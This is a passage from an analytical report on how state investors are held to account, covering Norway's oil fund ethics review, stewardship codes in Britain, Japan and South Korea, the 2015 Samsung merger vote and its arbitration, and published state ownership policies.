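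Campaigners also disputed that strict ethics weaken the fund's position. The environmental organisation WWF told the committee that a stronger framework would secure the fund's legitimacy among Norwegians and internationally, and so give it the authority it needs to influence companies. Norwegian civil society organisations argued in a joint submission (2025) that the fund's size gives Norway a special responsibility. Gjedrem also appealed to legitimacy, but thought it depended on a clear framework with broad support. Gjedrem and the campaigners may have different audiences in mind. A foreign government deciding how to treat the fund probably cares more about whether it acts like an ordinary investor than about its ethical standards.

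### What the committee proposed

Gjedrem's committee delivered its 430-page report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026. (An NOU is an official report by a government-appointed committee.) The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), where one of the members is a professor, summarised it in *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The summary mentions no dissent among the nine members. The table compares the proposal with the two earlier arrangements.

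| | Until November 2025 | Temporary guidelines | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council | Investigates and recommends exclusion or observation | Investigates and informs the bank | Assesses the risk of serious breaches but recommends no measure |
| Norges Bank | Chooses exclusion, observation or engagement | Engages, votes or sells under its ordinary mandate | Chooses the measure, normally trying engagement first |
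| New exclusions | Possible | Suspended | Possible if engagement fails |
| Published | Exclusions, with the bank's decision and the Council's recommendation | No new exclusion decisions or recommendations | Exclusions and the reasons for them |

The committee would therefore restore publication for the companies the fund excludes, but Tollersrud reports that the Council's advice to the bank's executive board would not be published. In the past, the Council's document often contained most of the justification, as it did for Texwinca. A rule that the reasons must be public could mean much less if the bank writes them and the Council's assessment remains unpublished.

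Cases that end in engagement are a bigger problem for accountability. Under the old guidelines, the bank seldom chose engagement, and when it did, the public could read the Council's recommendation and the bank's yearly progress reports. The committee would make engagement the normal first step. NHH describes a commitment to publish information about excluded companies, but not about companies the bank is still talking to. If the Council's advice also stays private, a company could remain in the fund for years after the Council had found a serious risk, and nobody outside would know there was a decision to question. A duty to name these companies, or at least to report on them after a fixed period, would reduce the problem, but it might also make some companies less willing to talk.

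The preference for engagement is somewhat at odds with Gjedrem's statement, when presenting the report, that the fund is not, has never been and should not become a fund for exerting influence. Engagement is an attempt to influence a company, whereas Graver's commission conceived exclusion only as a way to end the fund's complicity. Gjedrem may have meant political influence. Even so, an investor that keeps its shares while it talks to a company still profits from the conduct it objects to. The fund's small stakes also give it little leverage.

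The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026). In 2021, a unanimous Storting had treated the fund's two ethical duties, to earn returns and to avoid serious wrongs, as equally important. The committee thinks extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and reduce its long-term returns. It would leave the coal and climate criteria as they are, but the Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance argues that putting financial considerations first would weaken them in practice. The climate criterion was already fairly lax, since the bank has used it against only four companies, all Canadian, and nobody has defined what level of emissions is unacceptable.

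A state can legitimately weigh ethics against money, and a fund this large probably can't avoid it. But doing so calls for publishing more of the reasoning. If the bank keeps a company despite a serious ethical risk because selling would cost too much, Norwegians might reasonably want to know what the risk was and how much money was at stake. The bank would also have the most reason to withhold that information in these cases.

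The proposal on nuclear weapons drew the loudest reaction. The fund would still avoid companies that produce them, except those based in a Norwegian ally that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear power, which means the United States, Britain or France. The fund could then buy shares again in companies such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems.

### Reactions and the next decision

The Red Cross called investing in nuclear weapons indefensible on ethical and humanitarian grounds, and said it would signal to the world that such weapons are acceptable. Oda Indgaard, the Greens' spokesperson on fiscal policy, said the proposals as a whole would mean "complete ethical collapse". Critics from within Labour included Raymond Johansen, a former Labour state secretary who now leads Norwegian People's Aid, and Fawzi Warsame, leader of the party's youth organisation, who both opposed investing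 in nuclear weapons.

Parties on the right responded more favourably. The Progress Party supported giving the fund more freedom over its investments, and the Conservatives called the report "a good starting point", according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The Liberals, however, found the nuclear proposal "enormously problematic". Labour needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both oppose the proposals. It could try to pass the new framework with the parties that backed the suspension, but it would then risk a second quarrel with its budget partners over the fund.

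Stoltenberg declined to take a position on the individual proposals when he received the report. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go through a consultation before the government made its own proposal. Stoltenberg has also told LO that the framework from 2027 will be based on the UN and OECD standards for responsible business, according to LO's *Responsible asset management* (2026), the English version of Grova's report. Under those standards, investors should look for harm in their portfolios and act on it, but governments have wide discretion over how much to publish about individual companies.

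### Did published reasons bring the system down?

Norway's openness may have undermined its own exclusions. The fund announced a decision about Caterpillar, a well-known American company, the US government objected, and within three months Norway had stopped making such decisions. Selling the shares without naming the company might have caused less trouble, as none of NBIM's unnamed risk-based divestments in 2025 set off a similar dispute. The committee seems to share some of this concern, since it advises the bank to be very careful about how it communicates such decisions to companies and markets.

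But there is little evidence that retaliation was the cause. The State Department expressed concern, and Bache and the Norwegian government later discussed how other countries might react, but these were warnings about retaliation rather than retaliation itself. Selling in secret would also have been difficult in this case. Norwegian politicians were demanding that the fund sell its shares in particular companies, so an unannounced sale would not have satisfied them, and Caterpillar's absence from the next list of holdings would have been easy to spot.

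Stoltenberg mainly feared that the fund would have to sell its shares in very large companies, a risk that does not depend on publication. If the Council had applied the same criteria in secret and the bank had followed its advice, the fund would have lost the same shares and the same diversification. Fixing that problem means changing the criteria or who applies them, as most of the committee's proposals do. The committee also chose to keep exclusions and their reasons public, which suggests that it did not think publication was the main fault.

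Publication probably played a part by setting a precedent. Anyone who knew how the Council had treated bulldozers could ask why it should treat cloud computing differently. This is uncomfortable for a government, but supporters of published reasons had promised consistency as one of the benefits. The published decisions allowed Stoltenberg to foresee what the rules would lead the fund to do.

A more favourable view is that the system worked because it forced elected politicians to choose openly. In a secret system, a minister worried about Microsoft could have spoken privately to the bank. Stoltenberg instead had to explain the decision to the Storting and win a majority, and each party had to take a side. Norwegians know who suspended the exclusions and what reasons the government gave, and they can hold those parties responsible. In Bovens's terms, this is better accountability than anything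 the voting record has produced.

But "forced" is too strong, and the choice was less open than it looks. Journalists started the controversy by finding a company that the Council had not assessed. The suspension was proposed more than a month after an election in which the debate had been about whether the fund should divest from more companies, so voters had no chance to judge it. The Storting then decided in twelve days, before any committee had examined the alternatives. No recommendation on the technology cases was ever published, so its members could not read the argument that had alarmed the minister before they voted.

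Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, thinks weakening the Council will invite more pressure on the Norwegian authorities from domestic and foreign interests. This is a good reason to doubt that giving way to pressure makes the fund safer. Norway moved exclusion decisions to the bank in 2015 partly so that a minister could tell an angry foreign government that an exclusion wasn't political. That answer is less convincing now that a minister and a parliamentary majority have publicly stopped the process when a large American company might have been next.

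## Do stewardship codes hold state investors to account?

South Korea has had a more serious problem than Norway with political influence over a state investor. In 2015, its health minister improperly steered the National Pension Service's vote on a Samsung merger. Three years later, the fund adopted the country's stewardship code, partly to restore confidence in its voting. A stewardship code is a national set of principles, usually voluntary, on how investors should monitor companies, talk to them and vote. The UK introduced one in 2010, Japan in 2014 and South Korea in 2016. The codes were written mainly for private asset managers, but some very large state investors have signed them.

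### How a code works

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditing and company reporting in the UK, runs the British code. *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) has six broad principles for investors. One is that signatories "actively exercise their rights and responsibilities".

To sign, an investor submits two documents. The first describes the investor's policies, staff and conflicts of interest, and needs updating only every four years unless something important changes. The second is an annual report on what the investor did as an owner and what resulted. The investor's governing body must approve both, and they become public once the FRC accepts them.

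Codes differ in how easily an investor can opt out of a principle. Japan's code is "comply or explain", so a signatory can depart from a principle if it gives its reason. The British code is "apply and explain", so a signatory must follow every principle relevant to its business and describe how it did so. A fund that didn't want to publish its votes could sign the Japanese code and explain why it doesn't publish them, but it would find this harder under the British code.

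Four Korean public pension funds have signed their country's code: the National Pension Service, the funds for government employees and for private school teachers, and Korea Post. They are among 249 signatories, according to the South Korean Financial Services Commission's *Promoting Measures to Strengthen the Effectiveness of the Stewardship Code* (2025). Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF) follows the Japanese code. The UK code is open to sovereign wealth funds and to the pools that invest local government pensions, according to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet*. The last list under the previous British code had 291 signatories, including 75 asset owners such as pension funds, according to LexisNexis' *FRC announces final UK Stewardship Code 2020 signatories ahead of 2026 transition*.

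### Votes, reasons, checks and penalties

| | UK, 2026 code | Japan, 2025 revision | South Korea, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an investor publish its votes one by one? | It must link to its voting records | Yes, or explain why not | Yes |
| Must it give reasons? | For some votes | For important votes, including those with a possible conflict of interest | Yes |
| Who checks its reports? | The FRC | No official reviewer | A private-sector council or, for some public funds, the fund's own committee |
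| What happens if it falls short? | The FRC can keep it off the list | No set penalty | Feedback, but no rule for removing it |

The British code has the strictest check, but it leaves out most votes. The FRC's *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026* says that investors need not include complete voting records in their reports, and that linked material will not count in the assessment. The FRC therefore mostly assesses the few votes that investors choose to explain.

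Some public investors publish much more than that. LPPI, which manages money for British local government pension funds, lists the items it opposed at each company's meeting. In June 2026 it voted against several items at Horizon Robotics, a company registered in the Cayman Islands, and gave a reason for each group of items. Many of LPPI's reasons are standard paragraphs with a code attached, much like NBIM's.

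The FRC has also suspended its assessments of existing signatories for a year. Those that submit a report in 2026 stay on the list, and assessments resume in 2027. The FRC says it will contact any signatory it thinks would have failed. New applicants still have to pass an assessment. The pause gives investors time to adjust to the new format, but no existing signatory can lose its place over the quality of its first report under the new code.

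In Japan, an investor joins the stewardship code by notifying the financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), and sending it links to the required disclosures. The FSA then adds the investor's name to a public list, as its *Finalisation of Japan's Stewardship Code (Third revision)* (2025) explains. The FSA (2025) defends this light approach by arguing that detailed rules might distract investors from the substance of their duties. That is a fair concern, but the FSA lists investors that publish careful reasons alongside those that paste in the same sentence every time. The 2025 revision dealt mainly with other matters, such as helping companies find out who owns their shares and helping investors act together.

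A state investor can follow a stewardship code and still make its votes hard for citizens to trace, as GPIF does. It cannot buy shares directly or vote them itself, so outside managers do both. GPIF's *Policy to Fulfill Stewardship Responsibilities* (2025) requires those managers to follow its voting principles or explain to GPIF why they won't. GPIF publishes their votes only as totals for each type of proposal, so finding out how its shares in a particular company were voted means looking up each manager's own record. GPIF's *Stewardship Activities Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes its main readers as the fund's current and prospective asset managers. GPIF also has to present the report to its Board of Governors, which is closer to what Bovens means by a forum.

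### Policies or results?

The best-known criticism of stewardship codes came from a 2018 review of Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), commissioned by the government and led by John Kingman, a former Treasury official. Kingman concluded that the FRC's stewardship code did not work in practice. Investors described their policies but reported little about what they had achieved. He recommended that the code focus on outcomes, and that the government consider abolishing it if it continued to produce boilerplate.

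The FRC responded with a tougher code in 2020. It had 12 principles on the "apply and explain" model, and signatories had to report each year on their activities and the results. The 2026 code has half as many principles but keeps the annual report on outcomes, which should cover setbacks as well as successes. The FRC (2025) said the change would significantly reduce the reporting burden. By then, people were questioning whether stewardship was worth the effort and whether it harmed economic growth, according to IA (2026), a report by a working group of the Investment Association, the British fund managers' trade body.

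Neither version of the code fully answers Kingman's criticism. The FRC assesses the quality of a report that the investor writes, using examples the investor picks. An honest report of a failed campaign could pass, as it should, but an investor could also pass by persuasively taking credit for a success that would have happened anyway.

Dionysia Katelouzou and Dan Puchniak, legal scholars who edited a comparative book on stewardship in 2022, point out that the British code is based on the assumption that institutional investors together own enough of a company to control it if they make the effort. In much of Asia a family or the state has control, so even a diligent investor will usually be outvoted. They add that governments have adopted these codes for their own political and economic ends.

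Korean results from 2026 fit the first part of this argument. A new law required companies to get shareholder approval for plans to keep or sell shares they had repurchased, and 268 companies proposed such plans. The National Pension Service voted against many of them, including those of SK Hynix, Hyundai Motor and KT. Shareholders approved every plan, according to *Status of the National Pension Service's Stewardship Activities* (Jang, 2026), a report for the campaign group Solutions for Our Climate.

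Some evidence suggests that codes change what investors do. The Financial Services Commission credits South Korea's code with a rise in votes against company proposals, from 1.84% in March 2016 to 4.59% in March 2024. Solutions for Our Climate reports that GPIF's engagement on climate grew 3.4-fold in the four years after Japan revised its code. But these are before-and-after figures, and a lot else changed in both countries. The GPIF figure also counts activity, which was Kingman's complaint. The Korean study of early vote disclosure is stronger evidence, though it tests only publication, not the rest of the code.

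South Korea waited longest to deal with the problem. For nine years nobody officially checked whether signatories followed its code, and signatories published their reports only on their own websites, if they had them. The new system requires signatories to report on 12 items, and the Stewardship Code Council reviews their reports. It applies to asset managers and pension funds first, in 2026, and to other types of investor in stages until 2029 (The Asia Business Daily, *Stewardship Code Reveals Limits of Self-Regulation... Will It Overcome Effectiveness Debate?*). At a public hearing in June 2026, investment firms worried that the new duties would threaten their independence and expose trade secrets (김, 2026, *10년 만에 바뀐 스튜어드십 코드···'책임 실질화' vs '자율 위축' 충돌*).

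Lawmaker Park Hong-bae raised the opposite worry in October 2026, telling a parliamentary committee that 121 of 285 Korean asset managers gave perfunctory reasons for their votes, such as repeating that a proposal did not infringe shareholders' rights. Another 82 had voted for everything and 50 had not voted at all. These figures come from 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 스튜어드십코드 개정 실효성 지적에⋯이억원 "종합적으로 살펴볼 것*. The rule requiring managers to give reasons had evidently produced few useful ones.

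Park also complained that the revised code does not explicitly require review results to be published and has no rule for excluding investors that fail. The regulators had promised in a December 2025 press release to publish results every year, but such a promise is easier to drop than a rule in the code. The head of the financial supervisor told Park that he was willing to name poor performers.

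### How the pension fund came to support Samsung

In 2015, the Samsung group wanted to merge two of its companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries. Lee Jae-yong, the heir to the group, owned a large part of Cheil but no shares in Samsung C&T, which held a valuable stake in Samsung Electronics, the group's most important company. The merger would therefore strengthen his hold on Samsung Electronics. Samsung C&T's shareholders were to get about 0.35 of a Cheil share for each share they held. Elliott, an American hedge fund with about 7% of Samsung C&T, said this was far too little.

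The National Pension Service owned about 11% of Samsung C&T and held shares in Cheil. Its Korean voting adviser and Institutional Shareholder Services both recommended opposing the merger. The fund had an outside expert committee for difficult votes, which had opposed a similar merger at another Korean group, SK, only weeks earlier.

This time the outside experts never considered the case. Korean courts later found that Moon Hyung-pyo, the health and welfare minister, had pressed officials to leave the decision to the fund's investment committee, made up of its own staff. Hong Wan-sun, the chief investment officer, pressured members of that committee, and an analyst produced an inflated estimate of the merger's benefits to justify the exchange ratio. Eight of the 12 members voted for the merger.

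The pension service's votes decided the outcome. The merger needed two thirds of the votes cast and got about 69.5%. Of every 100 Samsung C&T shares, about 84 were voted, roughly 58 of them in favour, including the pension service's 11. If the fund had voted against, support would have fallen to about 56%. If it had abstained, support would have been about 65%, just short of two thirds.

### Prison sentences and damages

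A corruption scandal engulfed President Park Geun-hye in late 2016, and the truth came out when a special prosecutor conducted a criminal investigation into Samsung's dealings with her government. Courts convicted Moon of abusing his authority and Hong of breach of trust, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld both sentences in 2022.

Elliott sought compensation from the South Korean state in 2018 under the country's free trade agreement with the United States. It asked for US$770 million, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea ordered to pay nearly $50 mil. to Elliott over Samsung* (2026), and in 2023 an arbitration tribunal awarded it US$48.49 million plus interest and costs.

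The government challenged the award in the English courts, arguing that the National Pension Service was not an organ of the state under the trade agreement, so the state was not responsible for how the fund voted. This argument matters for every state investor. 최 (2026) reported in *정부 "'엘리엇 ISDS' 더 안 다퉈"…1530억 배상 확정* that a London court accepted it in February 2026 and sent the case back to the tribunal.

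The victory did not help South Korea. In September 2026, the same three arbitrators again found that the government's interference had caused Elliott's loss. According to Elliott, they concluded that the pension fund would have opposed the merger without that interference, so the state was liable whatever the fund's legal status. *Korea loses Elliott arbitration again over Samsung merger* (Choi, 2026) reports that Elliott put the total at about US$113 million and estimated that the government's challenge had added US$18.9 million to the public's costs. The government announced on 28 October that it would accept the award (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case*).

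A day later, a Seoul court rejected a claim by individual Samsung C&T shareholders. It found the exchange ratio lawful and did not accept that the merger was an improper deal to secure Lee's succession, according to 서울신문's *'삼성물산-제일모직 합병' 주주들 손배소 패소…법원 “위법 없어* (2026). In 2025, the Supreme Court had already upheld Lee's acquittal on charges over the merger. These rulings are consistent with the award because the Korean courts were judging the companies and their managers, while the tribunal was judging the government over a minister's role in arranging a shareholder's vote for the merger.

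This was accountability in Bovens's terms, since it involved questioning, judgment and severe consequences. But it depended on prosecutors who could seize documents and on a treaty that only foreign investors could use. The foreign hedge fund received compensation, funded by Korean taxpayers, while local shareholders received none.

### What South Korea changed

The National Pension Service adopted the stewardship code in July 2018. Board Agenda reported that the health minister at the time, Park Neung-hoo, said the aim was to strengthen the "transparency and independence" of the fund's voting and improve its long-term profits. Business groups had defeated an earlier attempt to create a Korean code in 2014. Critics said the 2018 decision was too weak because the fund would engage with companies only in special cases.

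The fund also replaced its expert committee with one that had a wider role, now called the Special Committee on Responsible Investment & Governance. The committee decides contested votes, and its members can call in a case that the fund's staff have not referred. The rule on announcing votes before the meeting followed in 2019. In March 2026 the rule's ownership threshold fell from 10% to 5%, which raises the number of companies above it from 39 to 267 on the April 2026 figures.

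The fund became more willing to oppose companies, at least for a while. It voted against 11.2% of proposals in 2020, 15.3% in 2022 and 13.8% in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *After Introducing the Stewardship Code, Increasing National Pension Opposing Votes* (2024).

The fund's private talks with companies are harder to judge. Jang calculates that from 2021 to 2025 the fund averaged 1.88 conversations with each company it engaged on a priority topic or an unexpected problem. The fund normally takes about three years to move from a first conversation to a shareholder proposal, and it keeps the company's name secret for the first two. Since adopting the code, it has publicly named only about eight companies and made two shareholder proposals, both of which failed. Jang's group wants a more active fund, so it reads these numbers as a sign of passivity. Some companies may simply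 have given the fund what it wanted, though two conversations would seldom be enough to check this.

### Which safeguard would have stopped the 2015 vote?

| Safeguard | Would it cover the 2015 vote? | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the vote after the meeting | Yes | None, since it would show only a vote in favour |
| Announcing votes early at 10% ownership (2019) | Yes, the fund held about 11% | Critics get a few days to object |
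| Lowering that threshold to 5% (2026) | The 10% rule already would | None |
| Detailed reasons when the expert committee opposes a proposal (2026) | No, the fund voted in favour and the committee did not decide | None |
| An annual stewardship report, with a review | Yes, but only afterwards | The fund describes its own conduct |
| An outside committee that decides contested votes | Yes, if someone sends it the case | It might well have voted against |

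Korean newspapers reported the fund's decision about a week before the merger vote, so Elliott and other critics knew how the fund would probably vote and objected loudly. They didn't know that a minister had interfered, and an early announcement from the fund would not have revealed it. An announcement might even have won the merger a few more votes, if other investors had taken the fund's support as the result of honest analysis.

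The duty to give detailed reasons applies only when the fund opposes a proposal, but a government that wants to do a powerful company a favour will usually want the fund to vote yes. Even a full explanation in 2015 would probably have relied on the inflated estimate of the merger's benefits. An outside analyst could have challenged the estimate, which would have been of some use, but would not have learned who had asked for it.

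The outside committee is the only safeguard on the list with a good chance of changing the result. It existed in 2015, and the minister's efforts to keep the case away from it suggest that he expected it to vote no. But the fund's own staff controlled which cases it saw, so letting committee members call in cases is probably the most useful of the reforms, and it requires no extra publication. Its effect would still depend on the members, whom the health minister formally appoints.

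The criminal convictions may have done more than any of the new rules to discourage officials from giving in to political pressure over votes, because an official who gets a call from a minister about a vote now knows that two people went to prison over the last such case.

### Has government influence ended?

The health and welfare minister still chairs the committee that governs the fund. According to Jang, the chair can also choose extra topics for the fund to raise with companies, and the governing committee, rather than the expert committee, decides whether to make a shareholder proposal. Jang thinks this arrangement makes it hard for the fund to stay independent of the government of the day. The Asia Business Daily reported that the health ministry announced the new disclosure threshold in February 2026, although the expert committee made the decision.

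The fund's voting in 2026 also matched government policy closely. The National Assembly had changed company law to strengthen small shareholders, and some companies tried to weaken the effect by amending their articles, for example by capping the number of directors. On 12 March the fund announced in a press release that it would generally oppose four kinds of amendment. It had never announced its voting intentions this way before. Only two large companies, Hyosung Heavy Industries and Hankook & Company, lost a vote on such amendments.

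Nothing here shows that a minister ordered the votes, and the fund had good reasons of its own, since it is usually a minority shareholder and the law protects it too. Unlike in 2015, the fund published a general rule before the meetings, applied it to every company and tied it to a law that parliament had passed. A state investor that openly follows public policy is easier to defend than one that secretly favours one family, even if the government likes both results.

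The published votes also show that the fund acts independently, though not always wisely. At LG Chem in 2026, a foreign investor proposed letting shareholders put non-binding proposals to a vote. The National Pension Service opposed this because it might restrict the board's authority. Jang found that 66 institutional investors had disclosed their votes, and the 65 besides the fund, including NBIM, all supported the proposal. The fund had supported the same idea at four other companies since 2022. Its stated reason is weak because a non-binding proposal can't force a board to do anything. Nobody could have made this criticism without the fund's voting records and explanation.

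Letting private managers cast more of the fund's votes would reduce the government's influence, and The Asia Business Daily reported that in March 2026 the health ministry was preparing a pilot with some of the fund's outside managers. But Park Yukyung, a former head of emerging-market equities at the Dutch pension manager APG, argues that many of these managers depend on the companies they are meant to judge. In The Asia Business Daily's *Institutional Investors Must Exercise Voting Rights Properly*, Park gives the example of Heungkuk Asset Management, which published a letter criticising an investment plan at SK Hynix in July 2026 and withdrew it a day later. Delegating the votes could therefore replace pressure from ministers with pressure from companies, which would be even harder for citizens to trace.

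So the government still has influence through formal powers that anyone can look up. The fund's disclosures, which looked normal in 2015 too, can't show whether the government also uses informal powers.

### Clients can leave, citizens can't

A private asset manager has a commercial reason to care about a stewardship code, because a pension fund can move its money to another manager if the first votes carelessly or drops off the list. South Korea's reforms build on this incentive by sharing review results with the public pension funds that hire managers. In September 2026, the National Pension Service said it would consider managers' stewardship when selecting them, according to *국민연금, 투자기업 점검 결과 의사결정에 반영…책임투자 강화* (양, 2026).

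Most Korean workers have to pay into the National Pension Service and can't move their savings if they dislike its votes, so a poor review does little more than embarrass it. The new Korean system is also softer on public funds than on private managers. If a public fund has an independent committee led by people from the private sector, that committee may do the review and pass on the results. The committee knows the fund well, but it makes some of the decisions in the system it would be reviewing.

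The codes' rules on conflicts of interest have a similar gap when the conflict is political. British signatories must describe how they put clients and beneficiaries first, and the usual danger is that a manager goes easy on a company whose business it wants. A state investor's most dangerous conflict may come from its own government, which may want to rescue an industry, please a large employer or repay a friend. Even an excellent policy on commercial conflicts might not have stopped the pension service from following the minister's instructions in 2015.

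The codes are also written as if everyone agrees that the goal is long-term value for the people whose money is invested, but citizens may want other things from a state investor. In 2015, many Koreans wanted the fund to protect Samsung from a foreign hedge fund. A government could have argued for that openly, but Korean law requires the fund to seek good returns, so the honest course would have been to ask parliament to change the law. A voluntary code can't settle what a public fund is for, and a ministry that owns shares directly needs an ownership policy to settle why it owns them.

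A more useful rule for state investors, which none of the three codes has, would require the fund to record every contact with a minister or an official about a particular vote, and to publish the record soon after the shareholder meeting. Officials could evade the rule, but they would have to hide the contact, and an auditor or a member of parliament would have something specific to ask about.

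## What does a published ownership policy bind a government to?

South Korea's pension fund had a legal duty to seek good returns, which gave critics of its Samsung vote a standard to judge it by. A ministry that owns shares directly may want dividends, jobs, cheap electricity or a domestic arms industry, and outsiders can't judge its votes without knowing which. Norway addresses this by publishing an ownership policy. Since 2025, the US government has relied on separate agreements with each company, including Intel. Policies and contracts can both limit what a government does with its shares, but they give different people the power to object if the government departs from them.

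### What the OECD recommends

The OECD (2024), in its revised guidelines on state-owned enterprises, recommends that every government publish an ownership policy. The policy should explain:

- why the state owns companies at all, and what it hopes to achieve
- what part the state and the other shareholders play in governing them
- how the state will carry out the policy
- which ministry or agency exercises the state's rights, and what other public offices do

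The government should also publish its reason for owning each company, along with any public policy goal the company must pursue. It should consult the public when it writes the policy, answer for it to parliament or a similar body, and regularly review how well it is working. The companies should report how far they have met their objectives. Otherwise the state should let each company's board run it, and should change what it expects of a company only if the company's mission has fundamentally changed.

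The OECD recommends that governments keep accurate records of communications between the state's ownership body and state-owned companies. This is close to the record of ministers' contacts that might have helped in South Korea, but it would not have covered a health minister putting pressure on the pension fund his ministry oversaw. The OECD also does not ask governments to publish the records.

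The OECD's guidelines are not binding, and the OECD acknowledges that countries vary considerably in how far they follow them. They apply only where the state controls a company, so they cover Equinor but probably not Intel, where the US government's stake is only about 10%. Whether they cover U.S. Steel is arguable, because the OECD treats a golden share as control only if it carries extensive enough powers.

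### A looser standard for wealth funds

Sovereign wealth funds, which mostly hold small stakes, have their own standard, the 24 Santiago Principles. Full members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF) agree to follow them voluntarily, but local law takes precedence, according to IFSWF's *Santiago Principles*.

Under Principle 21, as published by IFSWF, a fund should disclose its "general approach to voting securities of listed entities" and the main factors that guide it. If the fund votes, it should do so in a way that protects the financial value of its investments. A fund could meet this standard without publishing any of its votes.

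No one outside the forum has to check that a fund applies the principles either. When a fund asks to join, the forum's staff look into it and the forum's board decides whether it applies them. After that, members assess themselves. In 2013 the board began urging them to do this every year, and in 2016 it asked full members to submit the results, according to IFSWF. Members later agreed to publish them. The Norwegian Government's *GAPP Principle 21*, Norway's self-assessment, gives the status as "Implemented". Norway publishes every vote five days before the meeting, but a fund that published only a page of general remarks could give itself the same status.

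The IFSWF defends this flexibility in its *Santiago Principles*, arguing that critics who want detailed rules misunderstand the design, because funds have different purposes and governments have different rules for public bodies. Norway's fund, for example, saves oil wealth for future generations, while Singapore's GIC builds up reserves for hard times. These differences are a good reason for the two funds to invest differently, but a much weaker reason for only one of them to publish its votes.

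### Norway gives a reason for each company

Norwegian governments have regularly presented a white paper on state ownership to the Storting since 2002. In the current one, from 2022, the government gives six possible reasons for owning a company, including keeping head offices in Norway, preparing for emergencies and controlling natural resources. It also states the reason and the goal for each of the 70 companies the state owned at the time. Companies that mainly compete with others should earn the highest possible return over time in a sustainable way. The rest, such as hospitals and theatres, should achieve their public purpose as efficiently as they can.

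Some of the white paper is specific enough for citizens to predict how the government will vote. For instance, the government said it would lower the maximum bonus it accepts for executives at commercial companies from 50% to 25%. If a ministry then voted for a pay policy with a 40% bonus, anyone could point out that the vote contradicted the policy.

The white paper also contains ten principles for the state as an owner, and the 2022 version added a promise to be open about how the state votes at shareholder meetings. The government's annual ownership report mentions some votes, such as its support in January 2026 for splitting the defence company Kongsberg Gruppen in two. At Equinor, readers can often work out the state's position because the state owns 67% and no ordinary resolution can pass if it votes against. The promise matters more at DNB, where the state owns 34% and readers can't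 work out its position this way.

A new government can rewrite the policy. The 2022 white paper openly dropped the previous government's aim of reducing state ownership. But according to the Norwegian Government, the central principles, including the separation of the state's role as owner from its other roles, have remained in force through several changes of government since 2002. The Storting also endorsed the current white paper. No contract or court holds ministers to the policy, so they are bound mostly by the political backlash they would face for abandoning something that most parties support.

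### The table that disappeared

Norway's promise of openness was tested in 2025, when the state's annual ownership report left out a table it had included for the previous two years. In the table, companies rated how well they met the state's expectations, which the white paper sets out in 13 areas, from climate to executive pay. Norway's Auditor General, Riksrevisjonen (2025), counted 50 state-controlled companies that said they met these expectations only "to some extent" or "to a small extent" in at least one of four areas: responsible business conduct, climate, nature and risk management. In March 2025, it asked the ten ministries responsible what they had done about this. The report without the table came out in June.

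Several ministries said the table was misleading because companies had understood the answer options differently. This objection has some merit. The energy ministry pointed out that nobody had given the companies guidance before they filled in the table, and one of them, the gas pipeline operator Gassco, raised its rating on nature from "some" to "great" after attending a seminar.

But the ministries could have published their own assessments instead, and several did not even give the auditor any. For most of its companies, the trade ministry identified which expectations mattered most but did not say how well the companies met them. The culture ministry said its companies met the expectations and many had marked themselves too harshly, but it named no companies.

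The Riksrevisjonen report called the state's reporting "not satisfactory", the mildest of its three grades of criticism. It conceded that the white paper did not directly require ministries to publish their own assessments. The criticism was easier to resist because the ministries had fallen short of a general promise to be open rather than broken a specific one.

The ministries restored part of the information. The Norwegian Government's *Statens eierrapport 2025* (2026) includes a new overview of how the 20 commercial companies handle climate, nature and human rights. The overview covers fewer subjects than the old table, and the companies still rate themselves, so the auditor lacks the independent assessments it wanted.

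A more specific rule produced a clearer result. Norway's financial regulations require each ministry to write guidelines on how it will oversee its companies, adapt them to each company's character and risks, and send the auditor a copy. The same audit found that the education ministry's guidelines dated from 2007 and the energy ministry's from 2010. The trade ministry had one general set for all 27 of its companies, and the transport ministry used that set too. The transport ministry issued its own, more detailed guidelines on 7 May 2025, less than six weeks after the auditor asked about them, and the culture ministry revised its guidelines in September. The audit may not have caused either change, but the ministries couldn't argue about what the rule meant. Some of them had still ignored it for years, so even a specific rule needs someone to check that ministries follow it.

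The auditor can criticise ministers but can't punish them. It reports to the Storting, which can question them and ultimately remove them from office. In Bovens's terms, ministers therefore answer to a real forum for the policy. Other shareholders can also go to court if the state breaks company law, for example by treating them unfairly. A citizen who thinks a ministry has ignored its own climate expectations has no such right, and has to persuade a journalist or a member of parliament to take it up.

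### America's reluctant ownership after 2008

The US government took temporary stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG during the 2008 financial crisis (Built In, *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*). In June 2009, shortly before the government took a stake of about 60% in a restructured General Motors, the Obama administration published principles for managing such stakes. Under these principles, the government would stay out of day-to-day operations, put none of its employees on company boards and sell its shares as soon as practicable. It would vote only on core governance issues, such as electing directors and approving major transactions.

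At Citigroup, the Treasury agreed to cast its votes on most matters in the same proportions as the other shareholders, but it kept the right to vote as it chose on subjects such as directors and mergers.

The principles did limit how the government voted its shares, but they still let it set conditions before it put money into a company, which was its greatest source of power. In March 2009, while General Motors was asking for more aid, the administration made the company's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, step down without a shareholder vote.

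The principles did not promise a public list of votes either, but Congress had set up other ways to watch the rescue programme. A special inspector general reported to Congress every quarter, a congressional panel oversaw the programme, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined it regularly. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, notes that the inspector general still told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers weren't learning what companies did with their money.

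### Intel's contract

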